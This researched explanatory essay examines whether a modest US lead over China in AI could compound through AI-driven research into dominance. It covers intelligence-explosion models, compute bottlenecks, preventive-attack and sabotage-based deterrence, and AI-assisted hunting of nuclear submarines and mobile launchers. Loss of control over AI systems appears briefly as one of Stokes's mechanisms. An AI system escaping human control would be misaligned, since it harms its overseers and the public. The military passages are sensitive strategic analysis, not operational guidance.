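# Winner-take-most dynamics in AI and the incentives they create for leading and trailing nations

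## What is a lead in AI, and how large is it today?

Winner-take-most dynamics in artificial intelligence (AI) are processes that could turn one country's modest lead into a disproportionate share of the technology's economic and military gains. The United States and China both treat AI as a strategic technology. Some analysts expect that the country behind would race, steal, bargain or even attack before the gap grew too wide to close. They base this partly on claims about how AI develops and partly on older theories of how states behave when power shifts between them.

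A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of data on specialised chips, and they need more chips to run it for users. Compute is the computing power used for both training and running models. The leading nation is the state whose developers have the most capable AI, and a trailing nation is a rival state behind it. At the end of 2026, the United States leads and China trails. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the contest as fundamentally one between these two countries.

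Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Neither boundary is sharp. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar for AGI, the level of the most competent people, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. It also notes that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Two governments could therefore disagree over whether the same model counts as AGI.

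### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could keep it under control. Good was writing about humanity as a whole, not rival states.

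In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority great enough to let one project achieve complete world domination. A looser definition fits relations between states better: a lead that lets one state secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. Keeping it is harder than gaining it. The United States became the only nuclear power in 1945 but lost that monopoly in 1949. Bostrom argued that a project's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends largely on how far ahead it is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition took weeks and the nearest competitor were six months behind, the leader would finish before anyone else began. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

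In 2017 Russian president Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By the time *Killer Apps* (2019) quoted the remark in Foreign Affairs, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and China had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The essay warned against this thinking, arguing that the perception of a race endangers a country more than falling behind does, because it prompts everyone to rush unsafe systems into use.

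Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied Good's feedback loop to national rivalry in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once AI could do AI research, decades of technical progress might take only years, and that a short lead in superintelligence could prove as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological superiority over Iraq in 1991. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. By September 2026 President Donald Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote as part of a race narrative that has taken hold in the United States.

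Chinese policy fits that narrative less well. The US intelligence community's March 2026 threat assessment concluded that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both may be right, since a government can want to lead in AI without expecting one breakthrough to decide who leads.

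### Three meanings of a lead

People who say that one country is ahead in AI may mean a length of time, a ratio of capability or an advantage in use. A lead in time is the number of months between one country's developers reaching a given level and the other's reaching it. A ratio compares the two countries at a single moment, for example by the length of the tasks their best models can complete or the amount of compute their developers have.

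A lead measured in time can be converted into a ratio if the pace of progress is known. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a worked example, comparing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers offer only as a service. It uses a measure from the research organisation METR, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, and Mozilla found open models 4.4 months behind. A lag of L months with a doubling time of T months corresponds to a ratio of 2^(L/T), here 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

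If the doubling time halved, the same 4.4-month gap would amount to a ratio of about 3. Faster progress can therefore widen the practical difference between the two sides even if the gap in months stays the same.

Press reports often express a lead as a difference in test scores. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, for example, put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart in 2026. Such a percentage means little by itself, because the makers of a test choose its scale and scores bunch together as models near the maximum. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models against the best result of each era. On that measure, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-70B got 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7, but by December 2024 less than two points separated China's DeepSeek V3 from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A gap that small may mean that the trailing developer has caught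 up, or only that the test is too easy to tell the models apart.

An advantage in use comes from what a country's companies, laboratories and armed forces do with AI. According to JPMorganChase, the US government concentrates on the most capable models because it believes they will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while the Chinese government emphasizes cheap, "good enough" models, rapid adoption at home and exports to developing countries. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 count adoption and global distribution as parts of a lead, alongside the intelligence of the models. The Cipher Brief argues that the fastest military will win the race, regardless of who has the best model. On this view, a country could be months behind in developing frontier models but ahead in using AI in its factories or military operations.

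How much a lead is worth is a separate question from how large it is. In a winner-take-all contest the first to finish gets everything, as with a patent. In a winner-take-most contest a modest lead brings a disproportionate share of the gains, though not necessarily all of them. A formula that economists associate with Gordon Tullock makes the difference exact. If one side has strength x and the other has strength y, the first side's share of the prize is

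x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r measures how sharply the contest rewards being ahead. With r = 1, a side 1.74 times as strong as its rival gets 64% of the prize. With r = 3 it gets 84%, and as r grows its share approaches 100%. There is no agreed value of r for AI, and it may differ between fields. It may be lower in commercial markets, where customers can often make do with a cheaper second-best model, than in codebreaking, where a navy whose codes have been broken has no such fallback.

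### The gap in late 2026

Most measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models actually compare closed models with open-weight ones, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first public closed model to match its score and the day its weights became available for download, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, about three months, only because another 29 days had passed.

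This kind of figure rises by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, so a range is more informative than any single reading. Several flagship open-weight models released since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months more than Kimi.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months for the period from January to May 2026. Particular skills show wider gaps. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared scores in cybersecurity, where the Chinese model GLM-5.3 led the open-weight field but only matched the closed frontier of six to seven months before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning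 that uses photographs of half-built furniture. The cybersecurity figure has the most direct bearing on power between states, since the same skills serve espionage and sabotage. The trend there may favour the trailing side: in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

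Writers who compare the countries directly tend to give larger or vaguer estimates. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang put American labs six to nine months ahead. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan put the lead at "several months or more".

The American advantage is far larger in compute. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The American share is still rising, and was 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average AI chip has little more than half the computing power of the world average. The report attributes this to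 export controls and to China's reliance on weaker types of chip. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute higher, at about nine to one.

These ratios can also be expressed as time. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's compute grew at that rate from one-seventh of the American total, it would reach today's American level in ln 7 / ln 3.3 years, or about 20 months. From one-ninth, it would take about 22 months. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate Bogaart and colleagues give for the growth of new capacity since 2024, it would take more than two years. Parrack therefore considers compute the real American advantage, rather than the few months' lead in research. But the national ratio overstates the gap between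 individual developers, because several American companies share the country's chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

All of these comparisons miss some models, which can make the gap look either too small or too large. Raschka counts only models that the public can use and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than three months. A comparison that uses the best open-weight model to represent China can overstate the gap, because it misses any better model that a Chinese company or the Chinese state keeps private.

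The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Some developers probably tune their models to the public tests, which would make the published gaps too small. JPMorganChase argues instead that the gap is narrower than benchmarks suggest, citing the talent of Chinese engineers and the growing market share of Chinese models. This evidence better supports an advantage in adoption than equal capability at the frontier.

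Epoch estimates compute shares mainly from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. These records show where chips go but not who uses them, so a Chinese company that rents a data centre in a third country does not add to China's share. The method also probably undercounts chips that China makes and packages at home.

A fair estimate for late 2026 is therefore that the United States leads by three to nine months in models and has seven to nine times as much compute, though it is uncertain what either country keeps secret.

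### From a lead to an attack

Strategists distinguish two reasons for striking first. A pre-emptive attack is a response to an attack that seems imminent, such as when enemy bombers are fuelled and on the runway. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival poses no immediate danger. An attack on another country's AI programme would nearly always be preventive, because the attacker would fear what the programme might produce in a year or two.

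The argument that AI could lead to such an attack is a chain of four claims:

1. A lead compounds. AI speeds up AI research, so a head start of months grows into something much larger.
2. A large lead gives dominance, even over a rival whose nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate.
3. Dominance is intolerable to the states that would have to live under it.
4. States that face an intolerable future attack to prevent it. A proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on this claim, since under it states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

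The conclusion is less likely to be true than any single claim it depends on. If each of the four claims had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

Governments, however, act on their beliefs about a lead, which may differ from the facts used in that arithmetic. A trailing nation might attack because it expected a lead to compound, even if the lead would have faded. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear forces, that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. Conversely, a government that expects the gains from AI to come from years of gradual adoption, as China's emphasis on deployment implies it does, has little reason to start a war over a lead of a few months.

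## Can a small lead grow into a large one?

A lead in AI can grow in two ways. The leading nation may advance faster than its rival, which widens the gap in months. Or both nations may follow the same path, a fixed number of months apart, while progress speeds up, which raises the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's. Feedback loops in which better AI helps a country obtain even better AI could cause either.

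### The feedback loops

The fastest loop runs through software, which here means everything that improves a model except more compute, such as training algorithms, data and code. A developer uses copies of its best model to help build the next one, which does research better or costs less to run. The same chips then support a stronger research workforce, which produces another model sooner. If AI does this without human researchers, with each generation building the next, the process is called an intelligence recursion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the main delay in the loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a leading model.

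An automated research workforce could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day. In tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an error of perhaps a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level without costing more to run than today's systems, and that the company uses all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for paying customers.

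Revenue can also compound a lead, though more slowly. The best model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys more chips, which make a better model possible. Rendall and colleagues note that improvements in AI also draw investment into research on AI hardware. This loop is probably stronger between companies than between states. A trailing government can subsidise its developers, and customers who are satisfied with a cheaper model give the follower part of the revenue.

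AI can also improve the supply of chips, by helping engineers design better ones or, eventually, through robots that build and run chip factories. According to Davidson and colleagues, factories can start on a new design within weeks, but producing as many chips as already exist would take about a year, and building a new factory takes several years. Each loop favours different countries. The software loop favours the United States, which has most of the compute. Progress in chip technology would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well. If growth came to depend on building new factories, mines and power stations quickly, China's industrial base could make it a strong competitor even if it were behind in software.

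Talent and usage data tend to gather around the leader. Researchers want to work where they can use the strongest models and the most chips, and their discoveries help their employer stay ahead. A popular model also generates records of what users asked for and which answers worked, which the developer can use to train a better and more popular model. Both effects may weaken as AI improves. Automated researchers would make scarce human experts less important, and developers already train models for mathematics and programming on the models' own attempts, which software can check without users. The most valuable records may be those of a developer's own researchers at work, which its rivals do not have.

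Theft, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and the publication of open weights tend to narrow a lead because they pass the leader's gains to its followers.

### A model of AI-driven research

Economists have a standard model of how ideas accumulate, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI. Software quality, A, grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of doublings of software capability that each doubling of cumulative research effort buys. (This reading is exact when λ is 1.)

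When AI does all the research, better software enlarges the research workforce, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. A human workforce does not grow this way. If λ is 1, each doubling of capability requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. With r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. With r = 1, the doublings take equal time. With r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

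Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r for three subfields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

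Even these wide ranges may be too narrow. Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise. They used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour. Their data also come from years in which compute was growing quickly, so they may be crediting software research with gains that depended on larger machines, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would make r higher.

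Chan and colleagues calculate what would follow if the central estimates held. They assume that software efficiency initially doubles in 4.5 months, and they use the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01). Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. The average λ looks too high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and economists normally assume a value of 1 or less. But the conclusion does not depend much on this, since with the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

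### A fixed gap on two curves

Suppose that a follower runs six months behind the leader on the same curve. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. Now suppose that capability is 1/(T − t) instead, where t is the date in years and T is some fixed date in the future. This is a simple case of hyperbolic growth, the pattern that the model produces under full automation when r is above 1. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

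1 + 0.5/(T − t).

| Time before T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

The follower is never more than six months behind, but it still falls far behind the leader in relative terms. Two years before T, it is closer to the leader than it would be on the exponential curve. A small ratio between leader and follower today is therefore weak evidence that the ratio will stay small.

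The figures that Chan and colleagues use give a similar result. When efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader is about 2.5 times as efficient as a rival six months behind. By the time progress was ten times as fast, the same lag would make the leader nearly 40 times as efficient.

These ratios measure software efficiency, and a model's capabilities rise much more slowly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency). On that scale, a ratio of 40 is about half a jump. Trailing by that much would be a serious disadvantage in codebreaking or cyber operations, but the gap is far smaller than the one between humans and frogs.

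### Why the curve must break

Hyperbolic growth cannot continue all the way to T, where it would reach infinity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes a 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026, but birth rates fell. AI would eventually reach limits too, such as the energy that chips need and how much algorithms can be improved, although these limits may be distant. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching them.

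A different limit would probably apply sooner. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws attention to the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability could become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds came before it. Mathematically, infinitely many rounds could fit into four years if the first took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before. But if rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number can fit. If training and testing a new model always took at least a week, for instance, there could be no more than about 52 rounds in a year, however large the gain from each.

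Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord considers it plausible that generation times would shrink as AI took over from people, and that this would raise the growth rate. Once generation times could shrink no further, progress would continue as a steady but much faster exponential until it levelled off near a ceiling. For a follower six months behind on the same path, the ratio would rise while generation times were shrinking, hold steady during the faster exponential, and fall back towards 1 after the leader reached the ceiling, because the follower would get there six months later.

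The steady level could be high. If the doubling time fell from six months to 18 days, a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lag would amount to ten doublings. That is a ratio of about 1,000, the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord stresses that a constant speed-up of this size would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion without changing the shape of the curve. He also expects recursive improvement to make a winner-take-all dynamic more likely, because it would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

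If the leader and follower are on the same curve, however, that difference is temporary. It would last only if the leader used its time ahead to hold the follower back, or if the ceiling depended on something the follower lacked, such as chips.

### Compute and the supply of ideas

So far the model has treated labour as the only input to research. Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and a country's stock of chips does not double when its software does. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing their experiments better, and an explosion driven by software alone remains plausible. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits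 research, however large the workforce.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries, and estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58. But experiments may have to grow along with the models, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional labour is useless without additional experiments.

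The same observations thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to decide between them. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a figure from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the pessimistic estimate, because it amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant.

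A bottleneck may also allow a large speed-up before it binds, depending on how severe it is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which compute and labour are complements with a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weight on the two inputs, the same formula allows only a doubling.

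Scarce compute would make a sudden leap by the leader less likely, but it would also make it harder for rival states to overcome a seven- to ninefold American advantage in chips through ingenuity.

Thorstad objects more broadly that a claim of sustained explosive growth needs far stronger evidence than its defenders have offered, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies spent vastly more on research. Thorstad adds that the parts of a process that are hard to speed up limit the speed of the whole. If nine-tenths of the work took no time and the rest stayed the same, the process would run only ten times as fast.

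The model already includes diminishing returns through β, so they do not by themselves show that progress would slow. In the semiconductor industry, for example, Davidson and colleagues find that each doubling of hardware research inputs historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Ideas were becoming much harder to find throughout that period, yet the returns were well above the level at which a self-expanding workforce would accelerate. The research inputs include spending on equipment as well as labour, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

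Thorstad is more persuasive about how long acceleration could last. A value of r from early in a field's history is weak evidence about later periods, when researchers have already made the easy discoveries. But he is arguing against the hypothesis that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One or two years of acceleration could multiply the ratio between the United States and China even if it ended far short of that level.

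### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI does much of the work of developing AI. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collect. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither figure measures the speed of research. Writing code is one part of research, and if a company automates it, its staff may simply wait for experiments to finish.

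By Thorstad's arithmetic, research would go only about 35% faster if AI completed that 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. AI presumably helps with the rest too, but people would still determine how fast the research goes.

In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term there covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker condition than full automation. AI could be a major factor in this sense while overall progress stayed on its old trend, if it was making up for ideas becoming harder to find. An executive's description is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

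Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress across the industry accelerated in April 2024. The best score on Epoch's combined index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before. AI wrote very little of the laboratories' code when the change came, so automated research is an unlikely cause. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single new method can therefore change the pace of the whole industry, and rivals can copy it.

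The evidence on algorithms is similarly ambiguous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which corresponds to the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software and additional compute each account for half of recent progress.

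If software does account for that much, the software loop could have a large effect. But this does not show that AI is driving the improvements, since human researchers could have found most of them. Rapid progress in software could also either help or hurt a trailing nation. A country with fewer chips can stay close as long as it can learn or rediscover the leader's methods, but it would fall behind quickly if the leader's AI began to find new methods faster than anyone outside could copy them.

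That point had probably not arrived by the end of 2026. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automated research remain below the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are likely to be approaching it. A rival government might find it hard to tell when they cross it, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Even full access to the companies' data might not be enough to tell. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This could be the start of a runaway process, but it also fits a curve that never runs away.

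## Would a large lead give a nation dominance over a nuclear-armed rival?

A lead that compounds gives a country better software, but the country would have to turn that software into wealth, weapons or influence to make a rival obey. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that this conversion would not be automatic and might sometimes fail. AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with other ways of doing them.

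### From capability to power

Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and the resulting political effects. Loss of control and political upheaval could weaken the leader as easily as its rival.

Economic growth has the most obvious link to power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that the leader's economy would grow by tens of percent a year and leave its rivals' far behind within a decade. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether the leader could gain a decisive advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

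If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%, the faster one will be about 8.5 times as large after ten years. The US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US still has limited power over Russia on matters that Russia considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this comparison in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was discussing a Foreign Affairs article on AI and nuclear deterrence that he wrote with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official.

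An economic lead might also fade. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated competition between two economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, the technology spread and the two economies converged. In others, feedback from revenue and usage data turned a modest lead into extreme dominance, even without an intelligence explosion. The model assumes that AGI works reliably and can perfectly replace human labour, so it is better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is.

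The political scientist James Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, a power that would matter more than any weapon. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he expects AI propaganda to deepen scepticism and division, as social media has already done, mainly in the more democratic countries. If Fearon is right, AI could help a state damage a rival's society but not steer it, and the United States might be more exposed than China.

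On loss of control, the research organisation RAND (2026) argues that the value of AI to a country is its benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country that deploys AI faster than its rivals gets the benefits sooner, but probably the failures too. The political effects are harder to predict. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society. A government with the best AI but a bitterly divided public might struggle to use its advantage abroad.

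Most claims about dominance rest on military capability. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy, quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, states that AI "will decide the future of military power". How much AI decides military power depends on whether nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side.

### Two degrees of dominance

Proponents of MAIM distinguish subnuclear dominance from strategic monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance can win contests below the nuclear level, such as cyber operations, drone warfare or economic pressure, but its rival's nuclear weapons still deter attacks that threaten the rival's survival. A state with a strategic monopoly can also neutralise those weapons.

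Military dominance below the nuclear level could bring substantial gains. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks the first armed forces to exploit AGI could take or hold marginal territory in a similar way. If China led, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state would have an even greater advantage if it could clear its own networks of intruders while shutting down its rival's communications. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers would have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

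Nuclear weapons limit these gains. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, by Winter-Levy's figures, yet they cannot safely invade it and have failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more, as it usually will when its survival is at stake.

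The example also shows how little a nuclear deterrent may protect. North Korea's government has survived, but the country is poor and isolated. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would count China as almost totally disempowered if it ceased to be a great power, even with the Communist Party still in charge. Subnuclear dominance could conceivably end China's great-power status.

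### Why a disarming strike must be almost perfect

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The United States relies on missiles in silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies only on submarines. Russia and China also mount missiles on trucks. To eliminate a rival's second-strike capability, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons before their owner could use them, stop the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight. Horowitz (2026) concludes that AI's effect on strategic stability will depend fundamentally on whether second-strike capabilities survive.

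Suppose a rival has 200 warheads it could use to retaliate, and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attack would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

Treating each warhead's survival as independent is a simplification, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, which escape or sink together. An attacker with a 99% chance of sinking the submarine has a 1% chance of facing all 200. The average number of surviving warheads is still two, but the attacker now faces a small risk of annihilation rather than the probable loss of a city or two.

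Experts disagree about whether a strike that destroyed most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons would be worth anything. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal achieves nothing useful, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Advocates of "damage limitation", long an aim of US policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy points out that how much damage a country would accept depends on its leaders and on what they are fighting over, not on technology.

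A forthcoming manuscript by Coates sets the same threshold, under which the leader would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the manuscript for its definition of decisive strategic advantage. Many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once for the leader to meet the threshold, and Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough.

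### Submarines and mobile launchers

Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms-control negotiator, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles, so states would no longer be sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Submarines are the harder of the two to find. Seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels long distances, but the ocean distorts it, and commercial shipping adds more background noise every year. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of radar satellites to spot the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Laser satellites could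 detect even stationary submarines, down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so underwater drones would then have to follow it.

The defender can broadcast recorded submarine noise from decoys, jam sensors, or keep its submarines close to home, where its navy can protect them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States and Russia could station submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal. Submarines have temporarily lost their concealment before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, the Navy never came close to being able to find them all at once.

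AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. Crews hide them in tunnels and under bridges and move them at night or beneath cloud, but radar satellites can see in darkness and through cloud. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and pictures of China's military parades in Beijing can be used to train software to recognise the trucks.

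A truck carrying a nuclear missile that has left its last known position could be anywhere within a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time elapsed. Halving the delay between sighting and strike therefore cuts the area to a quarter. The defender can quadruple the area by driving the truck twice as fast, although the available roads reduce the effect. It can also build decoys, hang netting over roads and, in a crisis, attack the satellites. These measures don't require frontier AI, but faster driving makes accidents with nuclear weapons more likely.

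### Missile defence and command systems

A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could improve tracking and help tell warheads from decoys, but for this it would need reliable data on the decoys, which the other side can hide or falsify during its missile tests. An attacker can usually add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors, and it can use hypersonic missiles, which change course unpredictably. Winter-Levy cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

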